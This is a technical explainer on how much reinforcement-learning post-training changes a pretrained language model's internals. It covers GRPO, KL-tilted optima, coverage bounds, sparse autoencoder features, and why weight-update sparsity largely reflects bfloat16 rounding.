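# How much reinforcement-learning post-training changes a pretrained model's internal representations

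## What reinforcement learning trains, and what it could change inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a huge collection of mostly human-written text. All later training is called post-training, and a growing part of it is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RL only changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining or also builds new internal mechanisms.

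### From predicting text to earning rewards

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows pretraining. It still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example responses to instructions, which the model learns to imitate.

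Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that score well, rather than to imitate examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict those rankings, and the RL algorithm PPO tuned the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That is a large change in behaviour from a modest amount of training, but it doesn't show whether the tuned model gained any ability that its base model lacked.

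Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to mathematics and to instruction-following tasks that a program can check. Most RL runs begin from a model that has already been through SFT, so this report uses "starting model" for the model that RL begins from, whether or not it is a base model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped SFT and ran RLVR directly on a base model, rewarding only correct final answers and a required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, is especially relevant here because it was not trained on human demonstrations between pretraining and RL.

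### One step of GRPO

R1-Zero's algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. One step goes as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for R1-Zero.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, say 1 if correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
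4. It adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in answers with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so training reinforces it much more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal.

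Clipping and a KL-divergence penalty limit each update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by more than a set ratio. The penalty keeps the model near a reference copy by growing as the two models' probability distributions diverge. Its strength varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, while R1-Zero's was 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps of its 10,400-step run.

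GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just sampled. Unlike SFT, it therefore cannot train the model on a solution the model would never have written, at least within a single step.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can pursue the RLHF objective with a simple classification loss on pairs of answers. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Lambert classes DPO as "not an RL algorithm", but *DeepSeekMath* treats SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as variants of one paradigm, and *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) calls DPO an offline form of RLHF. The classification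 matters when interpreting evidence because many released chat models have been through SFT and DPO as well as RL, and a difference between such a model and its base model could come from any of them.

### Activations, layers and features

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

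Researchers look for features in a model's activations because the individual numbers are seldom interpretable. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French" or "a quotation is open". The feature's strength is how far an activation extends along that direction. Models seem to hold more features than their vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions can overlap without too much interference because only a few features are active at any one token.

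A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application. The SAE is a small network that turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths c, and then rebuilds x from that list:

c = ReLU(E(x − b) + b′), and x̂ = Dc + b

Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E and D are learned matrices, b and b′ are learned offsets, and the columns of D are the dictionary of feature directions. Training minimises the gap between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in c, so that the SAE reconstructs each activation from a few features. Ready-made dictionaries now exist for several open model families. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Google's Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope*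 (2026) provides dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

SAE features are estimates, and a plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the network uses the feature's direction. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is a caution for any study that only counts interpretable features before and after training.

### Four places to look for change

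Researchers can look for the effect of RL in the weights, the features, the output probabilities or the set of problems the model can solve. A result about one of these is often reported as though it also established how much another had changed.

The simplest way to compare a model before and after training is to count how many of its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, stayed the same (update sparsity). But this count doesn't show how much the model's function changed. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes many weights, yet the network computes exactly what it did before. Conversely, a small adjustment to a few influential weights can change behaviour across many tasks.

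The next level up is features. Researchers compare which directions exist, when they are active and what they cause, sometimes using a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. RL acts directly on output probabilities, which are the easiest level to measure because researchers can compare how likely an answer was before and after training. The last level is the set of problems a model can solve. This depends on how many attempts the model gets, so researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail the problem in ordinary use but can solve it when sampled many times.

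### A model with two dimensions

Reinforcement learning could produce three kinds of internal change. Reweighting changes how much or when the model uses features or behaviours it already has. Recombination joins existing features or skills into a procedure the model did not previously carry out. A new feature is a direction that carries information or causes behaviour after training but did neither before.

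In a toy model, the activation at each token is a point (x, y). In the base model, y is always zero and no later layer depends on it. Two features share the x-axis. The activation is (2, 0) when the line just written contains an arithmetic error, and (−1, 0) when the text is about to start over, as rough drafts do. The features can share an axis because they never occur at the same token, which is a simple case of superposition. The log-odds that the next word is "wait" are s − 3, where s is the activation's distance to the left of zero. The chance of "wait" is therefore about 12% at (−1, 0) and about 5% when the activation is not left of zero.

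Suppose answers that contain "wait" are correct more often, so RL rewards them. After training, the activation at those same rough-draft tokens is (−3, 0) and the chance of "wait" is 50%. This is reweighting, because the direction and its meaning are unchanged and only the strength is different. If the model solves a problem exactly when "wait" appears at one such token, training raises its success rate per attempt from 12% to 50%. The base model would already have solved the problem at least once in twenty attempts about 92% of the time.

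To illustrate recombination, suppose that a slip in the base model has no influence on what follows. Training strengthens an attention connection, so that an activation of (2, 0) at one token moves the next token to (−3, 0). The model now detects a slip and starts over. Every activation still lies on the old axis and keeps its old meaning, but the procedure is new. On a problem that needs five such corrections, the base model succeeds about once in four million attempts and the trained model about once in 32. So a large gain in what a model can solve does not require new features.

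A new feature would use the vertical axis. Suppose that after training, y equals 2 whenever a result fails the arithmetic check of casting out nines, and that this value causes later layers to make "wait" more likely. In the base model, no activation tracked this property, y carried no information, and setting an activation to (0, 2) would have had no effect.

An SAE trained on the base model would have two directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). It would reconstruct (−3, 0) perfectly, and it would also fit the recombined model, because it processes one token at a time. It would miss (0, 2) entirely. In a real model, which has many features, a new direction will usually overlap with old ones. If the new feature had pointed along (−0.8, 0.6), the SAE would have recovered 64% of its squared length and attributed it to the "about to start over" feature. A good fit from a base-model SAE is therefore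 decent evidence that features have persisted, but it can miss a new one. The distinction between reweighting and recombination is also partly a matter of degree, because a feature that becomes active at new moments must have been connected to something new.

### Does RL elicit or create?

One view is that RL elicits abilities the model already has, because pretraining has exposed it to a vast range of human reasoning, the reward carries little information beyond whether an answer is right, and an on-policy algorithm can only reinforce what the model already writes. *DeepSeekMath* reports an early result that fits this view. On two sets of mathematics problems, RL improved the accuracy of a majority vote among sampled answers but did not change the chance that at least one of them was correct. The paper concluded that RL had made good answers more common without improving the underlying capability.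 However, it compared the RL model with an SFT model, and the RL questions came from the same data as the SFT.

The opposing view is that RL can create new abilities. Each update changes what the model samples next, so many small changes over a long run can lead to procedures that the starting model would practically never produce. The usual example is *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also grew longer and came to include a lot of checking and backtracking that no one had demonstrated to it after pretraining. DeepSeek describes these behaviours as emergent. The accuracy curve alone cannot establish that, because both views would lead us to expect a rise from 15.6%, and the model could have learned to check its work from the many examples in web text.

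In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of what RL can teach by varying the starting probability of a correct answer. On one AIME problem, a Qwen model that began at 3.9% reached only 10.2% with an all-or-nothing reward, but 92.2% when a second model gave partial credit for intermediate steps. Its successful answers combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference derivation, which seems like recombination. The researchers take this as proof that RL can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. That seems somewhat too strong, since they tested a single problem that the model could already solve about one time in 25. When they trained the model beforehand until its probability of giving the right answer fell to 0%, neither reward restored the answer, although the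 model relearned some of the intermediate steps under partial credit.

The answer may also depend on the amount of RL training. Lambert, who has argued for the elicitation view, now expects it to hold mainly for lighter training. DeepSeek's RL for R1 used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining its base model, and that ratio has been rising across the field.

The question matters partly for AI safety. Many people suppose, with little direct evidence, that predicting human text makes a model's concepts more like human ones, which would make its reasoning easier for people to follow. If RL only reweights what the model already has, most of those human-like concepts should survive, but if it builds new features to earn reward, nothing in the objective keeps them human-like. DeepSeek skipped SFT partly in the hope of finding reasoning that human examples would have ruled out, and R1-Zero did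 depart from ordinary prose, mixing English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language in R1, performance fell slightly. These results concern the written reasoning, however, and a model can write strangely while using familiar features.

The other reason is that training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse a base model's SAE on models fine-tuned from it. This works only if the features persist. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that SAEs transfer well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but fail to transfer for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning keeps the feature space relevant but changes how the model uses it, so an SAE's feature labels may be misleading even when the SAE transfers.

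## What theory predicts about how far reinforcement learning can move a model

RL's objective limits how far it can move a model, and so does learning only from answers the model samples. Much of the case for the elicitation view depends on these limits. However, they apply to output probabilities rather than internal representations, and they are looser than they first appear.

### The distribution that RL aims for

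RL with a KL penalty has an optimum that anyone can write down exactly. For one prompt x, the trained distribution π should maximise

E_π[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer, R is its reward, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over answers drawn from π. The maximum is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for R and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*. Researchers call this exponential tilting.

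Suppose β is 0.2, correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and the starting model is right 1% of the time. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148 and Z is 0.99 + 0.01 × 148, or about 2.47. Each correct answer becomes about 60 times as likely, and each wrong answer falls to about 40% of its former probability.

| Answer | Before RL | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Usual correct solution | 0.008 | 0.48 |
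| Less common correct solution | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Very rare correct solution | 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| All wrong answers together | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The success rate rises from 1% to 60%, but the two common solutions keep their ratio of 4 to 1, and no one would ever see the rare one. Relaxing the penalty barely raises its probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the starting distribution restricted to correct answers. The multiplier in this example can therefore never exceed 1/0.01, or 100.

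The result is quite different if the rare solution is the only correct one. At β = 0.2, the optimum still gives it a probability of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but at β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, it gives about 7%. GRPO also rescales rewards, so its coefficient is not exactly equivalent to β here. Resetting the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, loosens the constraint further. In the table's example, a second round at β = 0.2 that starts from 60% has its optimum at 99.5%. The objective therefore allows tiny probabilities to increase enormously, as long as training finds the answer.

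Exponential tilting also cannot explain why some RL-trained models lose solutions that their starting models could find. It raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. Tilting can also raise entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a model with two possible answers is right 10% of the time and the tilt raises that to 50%, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The first version of *The Invisible Leash* argued that the tilt always lowers entropy and so narrows the range of solutions, but a revised appendix corrects this. When a long run such as ProRL loses solutions, the cause must be some difference between actual training and exponential tilting.

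### Can RL reinforce what it never samples?

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues prove that on-policy RL cannot add a correct answer to the starting model's support. The model never samples an answer with probability zero, so that answer never receives a reward and contributes nothing to the gradient. Its probability therefore stays at zero through every update.

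The argument works for a lookup table that stores a separate probability for each answer. Language models, however, compute probabilities with a softmax, a function that never outputs exactly zero. Every string is in the support, so the theorem excludes nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, below which an answer is unlikely to turn up in practice. If the current model is within a KL divergence of δ from the starting model, they show, one more update without deliberate exploration can raise a below-threshold answer to at most

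exp(1/β) · (threshold + √(2δ))

This bound is informative at the first update, when δ is zero. But with β = 0.2, it exceeds 1 once δ passes about 0.00002 nats, and the optimum in the table is 2.1 nats from the starting model, so the bound is of very little use for a full training run.

A long training run also samples many answers, about 5.3 million in R1-Zero's case. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of answering each question correctly, a run of that size would produce about five correct answers on average, and GRPO strongly reinforces an answer that is the only correct one in its group.

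Training on other problems can also reward the individual steps of a solution. Suppose a solution has twelve steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time, so its probability of writing the whole solution is 10⁻¹². If training on easier problems teaches the same steps separately and raises each to 90%, the model will write the whole solution about 28% of the time, even though it had never sampled it. The partial-credit experiment by Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues worked in a similar way, but from a much higher starting probability.

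Finally, the model uses the same weights to produce every answer, so training on some answers also affects others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives how one small update changes the model's probabilities at any point in another text. The change is a sum over the sampled answers, each weighted by its reward and by a measure of how similarly the network treats its context and the other text. An answer the model has never sampled can therefore become more likely because it resembles one that earned a reward.

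This spillover at least partly favours familiar behaviour. One component of Tomihari's similarity measure is the overlap between final-layer activations, which is high even for unrelated text. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means the same direction). When these overlaps are positive, this component of a rewarded update boosts the sampled token most, whatever the context, so the model becomes more confident in what it was already inclined to write. A second component, which depends on how the activations respond to training, can make finer distinctions. Generalisation therefore refutes the strict support argument, but it doesn't reliably lead the model towards unfamiliar solutions.

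### The cost of a weak starting model

Since the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the practical limit is the amount of search required. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient, the largest value of π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y. It is roughly the number of answers that must be sampled from the starting model π₀ to get a good one by chance. In the table's example, the coefficient is 60.

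They count reward requests and samples from a model separately. Clever exploration can keep the number of reward requests low even when coverage is poor, but not the number of samples. On their hardest problems, any algorithm must either request at least one reward for every eight possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that is exponential in 1/β when the model has enough dimensions. The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. An algorithm can find it by trying model parameters blindly, which takes exponentially long, or by sampling from the starting model until it appears.

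Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for algorithms closer to those in use. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, their variant of policy gradient (the family that includes PPO and GRPO) needs a number of reward queries that grows roughly with 1/α. Reinforcing an answer with probability 10⁻¹² would therefore take roughly ten billion times as many queries as reinforcing one with probability 1%, which is impractical. If the starting model does no better than random guessing, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

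That barrier depends on using an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. With a process reward, which checks the answer after every token, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the answer's length. An answer of twelve tokens with ten options each would take roughly a hundred queries instead of a trillion. In a small experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu on problems where the starting model's chance of success was close to zero, process rewards raised the average chance of success, while outcome rewards left it at zero.

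These results support a qualified version of the elicitation view, in which RL from outcome rewards alone needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally. But they are worst-case results, and the hard cases lack the structure that lets a model learn from easier problems first. The results are therefore better evidence about how much training RL needs than about what it can eventually achieve.

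### RL tends to find the nearest solution

A task usually has many good solutions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy RL favours the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence. With a 0-or-1 reward, each step amounts to discarding the wrong samples and moving the model towards the distribution of those that remain. This is the always-correct distribution closest to the current model. For a model that starts at 1% accuracy, the distance to it is log 100, or 4.6 nats. They prove that repeating this step leads to the closest fully correct distribution that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. The proof assumes a family of distributions with a convenient geometry that neural networks do not generally have, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the outcome of a real run.

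Their experiments compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs on the language model used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared performance on the new task with performance on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics.

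KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and SFT in a small image classifier that the researchers could train to convergence, and 71% in the language models. RL itself seems to have no special protective effect. In the classifier, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence forgot even less than RL, and SFT on an RL model's outputs matched RL. A simplified RL algorithm that learned only from correct samples behaved like GRPO on the chemistry task, so the reduced forgetting seems to come from on-policy data, with or without penalties for wrong answers.

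The evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting is weaker than the evidence that RL produces less of both than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO led to a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than SFT, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

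Reinforcement learning's tendency to stay close to the starting model does not set a fixed limit on how far it can move the model. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how far a single on-policy step moves the model in KL divergence, but thousands of small steps can add up to a large change. If every correct solution is far from the starting model, training has to move the model far to reach even the nearest one.

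### Reweighting outputs is not the same as reweighting features

Even if RL produced exactly the distribution given by the tilting formula, it would still be unclear what had happened inside the network, because the formula reweights whole answers and a language model writes one token at a time. To produce the tilted distribution, the model must multiply the starting model's probability for each next token by V(after the token)/V(before it), where V is the average of exp(R/β) over the starting model's possible continuations.

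Suppose two next words are equally likely in the earlier example. After the first, the starting model would go on to succeed 2% of the time, and after the second, never. At β = 0.2, the tilted model should choose the first word about 80% of the time. It can do this only if its activations distinguish beginnings that can lead to success from those that can't. If the starting model already has a feature for this, RL can strengthen that feature's effect. Otherwise, training has to create one, or the trained model will be a worse approximation of the tilted model. The same reweighting of answers could therefore involve no new features or several.

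The coverage results cannot establish whether real training changes a model's features, because they assume that the features are fixed. Foster and colleagues study models in which only a final linear layer learns, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also freeze everything below that layer. Their work shows that large gains are possible with fixed features if the initial features are suitable.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee similar internal representations. It was already known that, under mild conditions, two models with exactly the same output probabilities have final-layer activations that differ only by a linear transformation. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this can fail when the probabilities are only very close. They construct two models that arrange their activations differently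 but become almost certain of the same outputs, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero while the arrangements stay just as different. They also found dissimilar activations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. However, they prove only that such pairs exist. An RL run starts from the weights of the model it is compared with, so a wholesale rearrangement seems unlikely there, even if the theorem allows it.

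*RL's Razor* offers some direct evidence that RL preserves internal structure. Shenfeld and colleagues passed random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and checked whether paragraphs that were close together in the starting model's activation space remained close after training. On a similarity score where 1 means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 against its starting model, and an SFT model with similar task accuracy scored 0.56. But the paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, so a feature active only while the model solved mathematics problems would hardly have affected the score.

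## How many weights change

The first large comparison of models before and after RL found that most weights had not changed, which seemed to fit the view that RL only adjusts what a model can already do. Later work showed that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Nearly every weight receives updates, but most updates are too small to change the stored value in the usual number format. RL still seems to leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, but that pattern is weak evidence about features.

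### The first count

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with their starting models. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values in the two models differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights were unchanged. R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged despite its very long training run. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models they checked.

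The paper uses "RL" broadly. Its ten models cover seven algorithms, and six of the models were trained with DPO or other methods that are not on-policy. The four on-policy models ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%.

RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix in every layer. The only exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed.

The changes were sparse but not low-rank. The rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent input directions it affects. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries but affects every input direction, so the change has full rank. A rank-one change can alter every entry even though it affects only one input direction. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank was more than 99% of the maximum. This is weak evidence that RL needs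 so many directions, because scattered rounding errors can give a matrix full rank even when the underlying change is simple. Zhu and colleagues also cite a report that RL can work about as well when developers restrict the updates to rank one.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered by repeating two training runs with those weights frozen. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models scored slightly higher than the originals, at 41.9% against 40.3% on average for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% on mathematics for PRIME. Their final weights were also nearly the same as the originals', with 94.0% matching to within 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

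The match overstates how similar the runs were, because the frozen weights agree by construction. If these runs were about as sparse as the released DPO and PRIME models, only about 60% to 70% of the unfrozen weights reached the same values. All the weights matched to within 10⁻⁴, but at the peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would need roughly 200 steps in one direction to move that far. The experiment also had no comparison run that trained an equally large random set of weights.

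Separate runs tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the weights that changed in both models made up 59.1% of one model's changed weights and 33.2% of the other's, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

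Sparse updates also occurred without RL. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, whereas DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the main cause of sparsity is training on text the model already finds likely. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that on-policy data, rather than RL itself, reduces forgetting.

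### How rounding hides small updates

Most developers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has only 7 bits of precision, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.031). The gap between neighbouring values there is 2⁻⁶/128, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

RL updates are much smaller than the gaps between adjacent bfloat16 values. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whether its gradients are large or small. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 has to move about 6 × 10⁻⁵, half the gap, before it rounds to a new value. That takes about 20 steps in the same direction. Larger weights need many more steps because the gaps grow with the weight's size.

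| Weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Steps in one direction before the value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | about 330 |

If the training software stores weights only in bfloat16, rounding erases each small step and the weight never changes. Training software normally keeps a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between values, and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Small steps then accumulate in the master copy until they change the rounded copy. This takes much longer if the steps vary randomly in direction, because the typical distance they cover grows with the square root of their number. A weight near 0.02 would need about 400 random steps, compared with 20 in the same direction.

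The tolerance of 10⁻⁵ misses some changes. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. In an appendix, Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁸. The unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for a model trained with a preference method called KTO, from 80.8% to 52.5% for one trained with PPO, and only from 68.5% to 68.1% for the DeepSeekMath model. They did not repeat the count for R1-Zero, so 86.0% is an upper limit on the share of its weights that stayed exactly the same.

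### Nearly every weight receives updates

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a test of whether the stored bfloat16 value had changed at all. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT between 0.6% and 18.8%. RLVR still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but its figures were lower and varied much more than those from the fixed tolerance.

Two versions of ProRL, an unusually long RL project by Nvidia, had the lowest shares of unchanged weights, at 38.4% and 36.3%. Three other models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model left between 45.5% and 53.8% unchanged. ProRL also used a broader mix of tasks, so longer training may not be the only reason for the difference. But the unchanged share falls as individual runs progress. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a gradual decline during PPO training of models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.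 In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the share fell and then seemed to level off at around 80%.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate so that more steps would be large enough to change the stored weights, and they report that the sparsity largely disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that it mostly disappeared when they trained in float32, although task performance did not improve.

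Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO. At each training step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value, so the sparsity appeared after the gradients were computed. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run were never updated.

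Rounding explains fairly well why dense gradients produce sparse changes. At the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that Miahi and Belilovsky used, a typical update is too small to change weights above about 0.0008, and between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in their models were larger than that. The learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps, and more weights changed per step as it rose, as the rounding explanation predicts. On-policy data mattered much less at this scale. Even when the model trained on answers up to 31 steps out of date, more than 98.5% of weights kept their value at each step.

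Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the master copy and the rounded copy directly, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Across five RL set-ups, each update changed more than 99.4% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights. For one GRPO run, they also measured how many weights would appear to change in other formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
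|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The bfloat16 result holds in models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Across that range, Hu and colleagues found that each update left at least about 98% of weights unchanged. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that less than 1% of weights changed per step over almost all of an 800-step run, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Zhu and colleagues found that a much smaller share of weights stayed unchanged over whole runs. This is compatible with the per-update figures because different weights cross a rounding boundary at different steps.

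The sparsity is real for a model that runs in bfloat16, because the model uses the rounded weights, and a weight with the same stored value does exactly what it did before. But the share of unchanged weights depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate, so it is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The small updates that rounding suppresses also seem to be useful once they accumulate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bfloat16 requires a larger learning rate than training in float32, to compensate for the loss of these updates.

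Some of the difference in sparsity between RL and SFT could also come from RL's smaller update steps rather than from rewards or on-policy data. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that RL typically uses smaller learning rates than SFT, and their own RL runs became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons of likely and unlikely training text suggest that the data matters too, but those comparisons relied partly on public models and did not isolate the learning rate.

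### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity. Their training software accumulates gradients and stores the optimiser's state in float32, so small updates should add up if they keep going in the same direction. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 could move 3 × 10⁻³ in 3,000 steps, which is about 25 times the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values. If it still has its original bfloat16 value, most of its steps must have cancelled out or been unusually small.

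This reply seems right, but cancellation may not need much explanation. If the 3,000 steps had random directions, the weight would typically end up about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ from where it started, just short of the halfway point at which its stored value changes. Noise could therefore leave a large share of weights unchanged. It is harder to explain why the weights that do change are concentrated in particular places.

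Zhu and colleagues propose the Three-Gate Theory as an explanation. The gates are a limit on each step's KL divergence, the geometry of the pretrained model, and numerical precision.

The KL limit is the bound on a single on-policy step mentioned earlier. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. If the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction that the update uses, a step with a KL divergence of at most K can move the weights by no more than about √(2K/μ).

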